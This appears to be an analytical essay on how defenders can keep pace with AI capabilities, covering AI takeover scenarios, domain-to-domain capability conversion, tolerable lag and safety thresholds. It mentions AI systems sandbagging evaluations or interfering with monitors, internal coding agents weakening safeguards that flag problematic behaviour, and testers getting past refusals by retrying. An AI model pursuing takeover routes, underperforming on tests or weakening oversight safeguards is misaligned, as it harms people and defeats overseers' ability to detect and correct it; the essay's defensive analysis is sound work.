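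A defender may still be able to hold several fronts if it has committed its resources in advance. In *How to preempt attacks in multi-front conflict with limited resources* (2023), one player has a budget that it has already paid for, while the other must pay for every unit of force. If the budget is at least half the total value of winning, the player that holds it is certain to win every battlefield. None of these models gives the attacker a larger lead on one front than on another, so they show how the structure of an attack matters but not the additional effect of an uneven capability profile.

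### Takeover scenarios by the domains they need

Writers on AI risk have described attacks of both kinds. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* collects scenarios in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI acting for itself would need many of the same abilities. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers AI systems that set out to disempower humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes a project on whether AI could cause human extinction.

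| Scenario | Source | Abilities the attack uses | Leads it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge population of AIs with human-like skills | Karnofsky | General competence | None |
| "Cascading Collapse", a computer virus that spreads from banks to other services | Martin | Mainly cyber | One |
| A pandemic that kills many people | Sotala | Mainly biology | One |
| A tiny machine made from designed proteins | Yudkowsky, as Bostrom retells it | Biology, with ordinary persuasion and planning | One |
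| "Silent Strings", a political movement that seizes control | Martin | Business, propaganda and surveillance | Several |
| Hacking, then money, then people, then physical power | Composite of Bostrom's superpowers | Cyber, business, persuasion and control of machines | Several, unless ordinary skill is enough for some steps |
| A pandemic that kills everyone | Scientific American | Biology, persuasion, control of physical systems and survival without people | Several |

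The two pandemics are in different rows because the number of domains an attacker must be ahead in depends on what counts as defeat. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Vermeer's team thought a combination of diseases could probably be made almost completely lethal, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the necessary physical systems, could both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and could carry on after society collapsed. A defender that wants to prevent ten million deaths can't assume the attacker would need all four.

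Even a pandemic attack, which seems to depend on only one domain, requires a series of different steps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) finds that AI can speed up some parts of a biological attack and make information easier to obtain, but that the experimental work remains difficult. An attacker could therefore be far ahead in biological knowledge and still fail in the laboratory.

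Cyber attacks have a similar problem. A virus could cause enormous harm without giving anybody control. In a RAND scenario, the AI gains physical power by controlling robots, drones, and water and power systems. Hacking might be enough to take over such machines where they are already connected to networks. Where they aren't, the attacker would need people to act for it, which would take persuasion or money.

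Some scenarios, such as Yudkowsky's, involve several domains but require the attacker to be ahead in only one. Steps that take only ordinary skill add little protection, because the attacker will nearly always complete them. It is safer to sort scenarios by which steps would stop an attacker of human ability than by how many domains they mention.

Karnofsky's argument goes further because it doesn't require superhuman skill in any domain. Karnofsky thinks civilisation would be in danger if AIs had human-like skills and were at least about as numerous as people. Their advantage would come from their numbers instead of a lead in capability, and those numbers would also let them make many attempts at once. A defender with no lag in any domain could therefore still lose.

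Martin rates the type of scenario that includes "Cascading Collapse" as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity. Martin rates the totalitarian type, which includes "Silent Strings", as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. These ratings roughly fit the idea that a single success is easier to achieve than a chain of successes but usually does less damage. However, they are Martin's initial judgements, and Martin considers war, which can draw on many abilities, the biggest threat.

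### Can defenders concentrate on one link?

In principle, a defender can stop a chain of steps by stopping any one of them. In Kovenock and Roberson's model of a best-shot network, the defender guards at most one target but has to choose it at random, because an attacker who knew the choice could put just enough force on that target to win and almost none on the rest. The choice is harder to keep secret when the protection is visible, such as a law or a guarded building.

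It matters which link the defender strengthens. Suppose it can add 400 points of protection in one domain against the specialist from the invented example:

| Where the defender adds 400 points | At least one success | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80% | 0.6% |
| Where the attacker leads by 600 | 37% | 0.2% |
| Where the attacker is level | 78% | 0.07% |

Repairing the weakest domain provides nearly all the benefit against an any-one attack. Against a chain, the same protection does more at a step the attacker finds hard, where it cuts the attacker's chance of success from 9% to 1%, than at the attacker's strong step, where it cuts the chance from 76% to 24%. A defender that doesn't know which kind of attack to expect should usually repair its weakest domain, because that would cut the any-one risk by 43 percentage points, while the choice of domain changes the chain risk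 by only about a tenth of a point.

The attacker may be able to bypass the strengthened step. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that people often treat every listed step as necessary when there is another way to reach the same stage. Suppose the specialist's chain needs information from an insider, and the specialist has a 9% chance of persuading one. If it could also get the information through an independent hacking attempt with a 76% chance of success, its chance of completing the chain would rise from 0.6% to 5.4%.

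An attacker can also get help with its weak steps. Coey models a project as a series of tasks, each of which goes to whichever of a human and an AI does it better, so that output is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max\{q_i^{H}, q_i^{AI}\}$$

where $q_i^{H}$ and $q_i^{AI}$ are how well each does task $i$. Coey is writing about the economy, but a hostile AI with human accomplices could divide its work in the same way. If the accomplices could do one of the specialist's weak steps half the time, its chance of finishing would be 3.5%. But it would first have to recruit them, which adds another link, and any of them might report it.

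When there are several routes and each is a chain, the simplest measure of danger combines the two pure cases:

$$\max_{r}\ \min_{d \in r} A_d$$

Here $r$ is a route and $d$ is a domain it requires. The attacker takes the route whose hardest step is easiest for it. A later model by Kovenock and Roberson (2015) combines the two cases in this way. Its attacker has to disconnect a network and strikes one randomly chosen set of points that is just large enough to do so.

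Many unlikely routes can add up to a serious risk. The all-rounder has a 1.4% chance of completing one three-step chain, but a 24% chance of completing at least one if it tries twenty independent chains. That is about the same as its chance of at least one success in three domains at parity.

Guarding one link therefore works best when every important route passes through it. Shutting down the computers a hostile AI runs on, as Christiano suggests, would block most of the routes in the table if the defenders acted early enough. It would do much less against an engineered pandemic that had already begun, because the disease would keep spreading without the AI.

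## Can a lead in one domain be turned into a lead in another?

Conversion means using a lead in one domain to gain a lead in another. For example, a system that is excellent at AI research and poor at hacking could use its research skill to train a version of itself that hacks well. This matters to a defender who guards only the decisive domains, because that strategy relies on the attacker's weak domains staying weak. The defender can plan around today's lag profile if conversion takes years, but not if it takes a week, because the profile would be out of date before anyone could act on it.

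### The case for fast conversion

Bostrom argues that once a superintelligent system can raise its own intelligence, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach", meaning that it can develop the abilities it lacks. This distinguishes intelligence amplification from the other five superpowers on his list. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that uses strong research skills to build its own social skills.

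The system would work much as an AI company does. It would choose a skill it lacks, collect examples or build a practice environment, train a copy of itself, test the copy and repeat. Once a copy was a better researcher than the original, it could take over the research, and the next round would go faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky treats intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, which means achieving chosen outcomes in many kinds of situation with little time, computing power or preparation. *General intelligence* compares humans with chimpanzees and argues that humans have some central ability that lets them learn physics and engineering, although evolution gave them no instincts for either. If an AI has a similar ability, a low score in hacking may only mean that it hasn't yet had a reason to learn it. This argument doesn't depend on the AI being skilled at AI research.

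Neither argument establishes how long conversion takes. Humans worked out relativity and built skyscrapers, but doing so took many people and many generations. Superintelligence is also within humanity's indirect reach if people can ever build it. An ability can be within indirect reach and still be decades away, so the dispute is mostly about speed.

An attacker might also get an ability without learning it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if a company soon trains an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Once it had copied the model's files, an attacker with a lead in hacking would have rough parity with the defender in everything the model can do. Hiring people is less effective because it adds at most expert human skill, and the defender can hire experts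 too.

### What slows conversion down

Some parts of the work may not go any faster however good the AI is. Suppose that gaining an ability normally takes time $T_0$, and that AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster. The new time is

$$T = T_0\left[(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}\right]$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Take an ability that normally needs 12 months of work, and an AI that does its share a hundred times faster:

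| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time to gain the ability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 weeks |
| 99% | 1 week |

Raising $s$ from a hundred to a million would barely change the first row, because the result depends almost entirely on the share of the work that stays slow.

Thomas Kwa of METR has applied similar reasoning to AI companies. Kwa argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If the other work takes half of everyone's time, output can at most double. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and a strict bottleneck is the most pessimistic case, since people can often find ways around a slow step.

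The share of the work that is slow probably depends on which ability the attacker wants. In hacking, a computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, so a system can practise millions of times. For persuasion, an AI could practise on simulated people, but somebody would eventually have to check the results on real ones, and the largest persuasion study had nearly 77,000 participants. Biology experiments have to wait for cells to grow and equipment to arrive, and models have had the most trouble with experimental work. Planning over months gives feedback only after months, unless a simulation is realistic enough to replace real-world testing.

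Human institutions also cause delays, and they may slow defence more than attack. Richard Danzig argues that AI's military effect depends on how well armed forces absorb it. This applies to attackers that must work through an army or a company, but an AI that acts through stolen accounts can avoid waiting for approval. The defender usually can't, because it needs permission to change other people's software, laws or laboratories.

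### How good AI is at AI research

If AI research is the ability that unlocks the others, its own profile matters. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated in November how often its coding agents finish tasks for its researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long each task would take a person:

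| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in ability.

The agents' success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, the agents would complete both unaided about 20% of the time. Human help raises that figure, but a misaligned system working in secret would get less help.

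In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, described research as a series of steps in which failure at any one can hold up the rest. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, a human had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

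The same weakness in judgement appears in other tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

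Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents a harder task in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some directions the agents had proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents had dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

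Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor's team is also known for doubting that AI will rapidly improve itself, as the essay acknowledges. Some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may come from the software around the model, which could be easier to fix than the model. The experiment still suggests that agents in 2026 couldn't reliably do the part of research in which nobody knows in advance what success looks like.

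However, a system doesn't need good judgement about every research question to get better at hacking, because hacking has clear signs of success. Weak judgement may therefore protect defenders least in hacking, where conversion is already easiest.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

AI seems to be speeding up AI research despite these weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, infer that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level.

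The forecasters changed their dates as a result. Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
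| Extend the level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the forecasters' own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

All of the forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The time between those two milestones is, in effect, a forecast of how long it takes to turn a lead in one domain into a lead in others. If they are right, an AI that leads in AI research could gain a lead in almost every kind of office work within months.

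The methods agree partly because they rely on similar evidence. Most extend a recent trend, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. Outsiders can't fully check that report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was also redacted. That analysis would have been the best available evidence on how much of the work stays slow.

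METR's estimate also concerns general progress. It doesn't show an AI using a lead in research to acquire a particular skill it lacked, and nobody seems to have measured that directly.

A writer on an AI forum said that more jagged capabilities lower the probability of doom from superintelligence, but that a comparative advantage in coding or AI research raises it. A commenter objected that jaggedness could bring the danger sooner, because an AI might need only one superhuman ability to win. AI research deserves separate treatment because it is the skill an AI would use to repair its weaknesses. An AI with great strengths and great weaknesses is safer than its strengths suggest only while it can't make those repairs.

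### Whether the defender can convert too

A defender can also train a model for one domain, give it better tools, or use more computing power on the problem. Each of these has quickly raised some model's performance.

Z.ai may offer the clearest 2026 example. The British and American institutes ran its GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 24%. About two months after GLM-5.2 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54%. Differences between the institutes' testing and Z.ai's could explain part of the rise, and GLM-5.3 may be better at everything. Even so, a trailing developer seems to have improved a lot in a decisive domain within one release cycle.

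Tuning a model for one skill can also strengthen a related one. OpenAI optimised GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2, for long coding jobs, and describes it as significantly stronger in cybersecurity. The coding training might have caused that improvement, or OpenAI might have trained the model on security work too.

Tools and computing power can improve a model's performance without retraining, as the helper model did in the persuasion experiments and the larger token limit did in the study of cyber time horizons. But the persuasion helper was a version of a stronger model, and a defender might not have access to a model that capable.

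Companies can redirect computing power within days. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. Over the next week, in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI tracked, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models' use rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. A company could shift as much computing power towards a defensive model.

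Moving people takes longer. EconoTimes reports that the workweeks OpenAI spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff changed roles after a July security incident.

An attacker can use all these methods too. The defender will often have more computing power and can work in the open, but it starts late if it waits to see which domain the attacker has chosen. The defender also has to check that a model it has just trained to hack is still aligned. A misaligned AI would face a similar problem, because its retrained successor might not share its goals, but it might accept a risk that a careful defender wouldn't.

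Specialised training will help either side more if abilities are "contingent", meaning that each needs its own work, than if they are "deep". A defender can reduce the disadvantage of starting late by preparing specialists in the decisive domains before it needs them, or at least by collecting the training data and reserving the computing power.

### A timing test

Guarding only the decisive domains works while

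$$T_{\text{convert}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

The left side is the time from the attacker's first move towards a new ability until it has a decisive lead in that ability. The right side is the time until the defender notices, plus the time it then needs to put working protection in place.

In an invented example, the attacker needs an ability that would take 12 months to gain at the historical pace. Testers check for it every three months, so they notice it at most three months late, and the defender needs two more months to respond. The strategy works if conversion takes more than five months, so the pace must stay below 2.4 times its historical level. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, spans that limit. Monthly testing would raise the limit to four times.

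Each part of the inequality needs its own evidence:

| Quantity | What would estimate it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to convert | Months a developer takes to lift a model in one weak domain, with a record of the computing power and human help | About two months from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, with different testers |
| Time to notice | Delay between a model gaining an ability and outsiders reporting it | Forecasters gave METR's finding less than a 4% chance under three months before it appeared |
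| Time to respond | Delay between a warning and a protection that works outside the laboratory | OpenAI cut Astra's computing power within a week, but only inside its own company |

Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general but well behind it in cyber. Testers could easily add to the first row by running its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same cyber tasks to see how much of that gap Moonshot had closed in a little over three months. A company could run a more direct experiment by having its agents improve a model from poor to excellent at one harmless skill, such as an obscure programming language, with as little human help as possible.

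Noticing is probably the hardest to estimate. The forecasters in the second row study AI progress for a living, and their most aggressive model still gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times or more by November. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that progress wasn't accelerating, because the evidence was in models that Anthropic used internally. A system could also avoid attention by scoring below its real ability or interfering with the people watching it. EconoTimes notes an OpenAI incident report from October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

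Signs that don't depend on the attacker's test scores would help. One is unexplained computing work, since training a model in a new domain uses many chips. Large orders of biological material might be another. A company could measure how long it takes to notice such training by running a drill in which one team secretly trains a model in a new skill without warning the monitoring team. If the monitors usually noticed only after training had finished, the company would have to prepare its defences in advance.

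## Can a tolerable lag be set and checked in advance?

A defender can watch for an attacker's new abilities, but it also needs to know in advance how much lag it can tolerate. It has to work out this limit, $T_d$, separately for each decisive domain $d$, because the limit depends on how quickly it can put protection in place there. If an attack needs several steps, staying within the limit at one of them may be enough.

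### Attack time minus deployment time

A capable model protects nobody until someone uses it to build a protection and puts that protection in place. Suppose an attacker gains a dangerous ability today. The defender's AI gains the same ability $L_d$ months later, and deploying a protection takes another $R_d$ months. If the attacker needs $P_d$ months to turn its ability into a decisive attack, the defender is in time when

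$$L_d + R_d \le P_d$$

The tolerable lag is therefore

$$T_d = P_d - R_d$$

The table gives the attacker seven months in every case, so only the deployment time differs. Most of the figures are invented. The 11 months for a vaccine is roughly the time from January 2020, when scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus, to December 2020, when Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed large trials.

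| Protection | Attack time (months) | Deployment time (months) | Tolerable lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for a browser that updates itself | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Vaccine against a new disease | 7 | 11 | −4 |
| New law, with an agency to enforce it | 7 | 24 | −17 |

A defender six months behind would just manage to patch the browser in time. The same defender would be far too late with the vaccine, where a tolerance of minus four months means the defender must have the ability four months before the attacker does. Even that figure is optimistic, because most people waited months after December 2020 for a dose.

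In this formula, cutting a month from deployment helps as much as cutting a month from the lag. A defender that can't improve its AI can still install updates automatically, stockpile protective equipment or agree on emergency procedures in advance. Institutions are probably the hardest part to speed up. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that AI already moves too fast for them, and describes "pacing" as choosing the speed of AI development according to how secure and resilient society is. In the formula, slower development gives defenders more time to deploy protections before the next dangerous ability arrives.

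The attack time is the least certain part. An attacker that lacks only one ability and has prepared everything else might need only days once it gains that ability, which would make nearly every tolerance negative.

### Early access to Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence on deployment time, because in 2026 some defenders could use a much stronger model before most attackers had anything like it. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. Mozilla got access to the model and used it to search its Firefox browser for security flaws.

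Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. The model wasn't the only cause, because Mozilla also greatly improved its methods for steering models, running them at scale and filtering out false reports, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The number of fixes also doesn't show how many serious flaws remain.

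Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* was nevertheless very optimistic, saying that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Until then, it says, the industry had largely fought attackers to a draw. It adds that eliminating exploits had never been a realistic goal, so companies had instead tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them.

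The personal blog post *a year to fix security* describes similar help for other organisations. Two programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, used frontier models to help companies, foundations and governments fix security flaws before openly available models caught up. The post says the programmes did a lot of good, but that GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, now lets almost anyone run attacks continuously with little human involvement.

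AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and in July it estimated that time at four to seven months in cyber. Defenders can't count on more time after a model is released, because its developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

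A lag measured in months also leaves out price. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek sometimes succeeded by luck, but not if it always stalled at the same step.

The Last Ones gives a rough check on the preparation time. In July, Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, three to four months after Mythos Preview first did so. Mozilla's month of intensive fixing fits well within that time. An organisation that needed six months to test and install an update would not have been ready in time, even with access to the same model.

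### Why a measured lag can miss a sudden jump

A measured lag is the time since the leader passed the trailing system's present level. The defender needs to know how long it will take to reach the leader's present level. These two times are equal only if the lag stays constant, and a sudden jump in capability can make them differ.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview packed more than eight months of ordinary progress into two. A rival that was four months behind before such a jump and kept improving at the ordinary pace would need four months to reach the leader's pre-jump level and another eight to reach the new one. It would catch up to that new level 12 months after the jump began, or ten months after the leader finished it. But if testers measured the lag on the day the leader finished, they would still find four months, because the rival would be at a level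 the leader had passed four months earlier.

A lagging defender could therefore nominally meet a five-month tolerance and still wait ten months. In 2026 the trailing developers caught up faster than this calculation assumes, as Kimi K3's result shows. AISI had declined to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the April jump. Anyone who had counted on ten months to prepare would have had less time than they planned for.

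The time between a warning and a release can also be very short. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough to fix the worst flaws in a few programs, but Mozilla spent twice that long on its April fixes.

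### A fix protects people only once they install it

Deployment ends when users have the update, not when a developer has written it. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had used public but unshipped Firefox security fixes to build working one-click exploits for six releases. Until those fixes shipped, they didn't protect users, but attackers could use them to find the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic found the same weakness with its own model. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Those attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Building an exploit from a patch used to require scarce experts, so users had more time to update. Attacks now take less time to build, so the tolerable lag is shorter.

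A lead in cyber can therefore help a defender a great deal, but only as far as the defender can get fixes installed. Firefox is a favourable case because one organisation controls the code and can send updates to users. Finding more flaws with better AI would do little for a hospital with an old scanner, which may have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix and then for a safe time to switch the machine off.

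The 2026 experience also tested only a defender with a lead. The company with the strongest model chose to share it with defenders, which a misaligned system wouldn't do. A weaker model could use Mozilla's methods, but the attacker's stronger model might still find flaws that the weaker one missed.

Testers could measure how much that matters by having a model from two months ago repair a copy of some widely used software, then having today's best model attack it. They could repeat this with defending models from four, six and eight months ago. The age of the oldest one that still stopped most attacks would be a rough tolerable lag for cyber if deployment were instant, and testers could subtract a realistic deployment time from it. Both sides would need good tools and equal budgets, because Mozilla's experience suggests that technique can matter as much as the model.

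### One limit for everything

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether one measurement could set a limit on AI in general. On 22 November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits a week later, with safeguards before each step up.

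A language model gives a probability to each possible next token in a text. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that really came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$ when the loss uses natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's published scores are logarithms of perplexity. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki didn't name a first limit, but expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

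The best argument for such a measure is that it might warn of abilities nobody has thought to test, which a list of thresholds for known domains can't do. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next abilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the figures he used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

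*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same loss, so judged by loss alone, the lag between them would be close to zero. But their capability differed by 22 points. If those points are on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they represent about 19 months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

OpenAI's chart shows the same problem over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3, so it may be more informative about the newest models than about earlier ones.

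The other two drawbacks Kaplan describes concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their training in ways that make loss look worse without making the model weaker. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

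Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming perplexity. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler trick.

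Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's entire improvement since GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test text.

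Larsen and colleagues worry more about companies accumulating better methods that they can't yet use. If companies had to stop at a certain loss but kept discovering such methods, they could improve their systems very quickly once the limit ended or someone broke it. Thieves could also steal the methods. Defenders would then face another jump like April's, perhaps a larger one. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worthwhile because it would gain time, but they would prefer to limit the discovery of new methods too.

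Limits on training scale have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many planned AI laws were based on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer.

### Separate thresholds for each domain

AI companies also publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards, typically with separate thresholds for cyber, biology and AI research. A model that became much better at hacking would cross the cyber threshold whatever its pretraining loss. For example, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and a limit on pretraining loss might not have detected that training.

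A domain threshold describes what one model can do, so it still does not set a tolerable lag, which is how long a defender can be without an ability that an attacker has. But crossing the threshold can mark the start of the time defenders have to prepare. If a closed model crosses the cyber threshold today and open-weight models usually follow in four to seven months, defenders should plan to finish preparing within four.

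The frameworks also differ on which domains to include. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, whereas Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. If a framework sets no threshold for a domain, it has no starting point for measuring lag there.

Even a well-chosen threshold needs a reliable test, and a model's ability to do AI research has proved difficult to test. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been low. *Claude Opus 4.6 system card part 2 frontier alignment* agrees with the safety level Anthropic chose for that model but says the process for choosing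 levels was breaking down and might not give the right level for the next model.

Kaplan suggests something closer to a profile than a single limit. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. None of these replaces testing cyber or biology capabilities, but tracking the research speedup would help defenders judge how quickly their other measurements might go out of date.

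A general limit and domain thresholds can work together. A limit on loss could slow the whole frontier and give every defence more time, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether to spend that time on software or on vaccines.

### What hides the true profile

Tests can become too easy before anyone replaces them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems had to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later the test was too easy to be useful. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

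When the leading system nears this kind of ceiling, testers lose the ability to measure the gap before they lose the ability to measure the lag. If a trailing system can manage eight-hour tasks, testers can still look up when the leader first managed them. But they can't tell whether the leader now manages 16-hour or 60-hour tasks, so they don't know how much the trailing system must improve to match it. Once the trailing system nears the ceiling too, they can't measure the lag either.

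Unreleased models make lags look shorter than they are. Anthropic's chart of its own models includes three from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If leading companies typically keep models internal for three months, any lag calculated from release dates is three months too short for a defender attacked by one of those internal models.

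Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools and tuning. AISI did little elicitation for the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities as a result. A model may also score below its real ability on purpose, and testers can't yet reliably rule that out.

Since most of these errors make an attacker look weaker, a cautious defender should compare the highest plausible lag with the lowest plausible tolerance, rather than compare its best estimates of the two. In an invented example, the measured lag is four months and the tolerance is between five and eight, so the defender seems safe. But if measurement error could add two months to the lag and unreleased models could add three, the true lag might be nine months, which is above even the highest estimate of the tolerance.

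### Domains that nobody can measure

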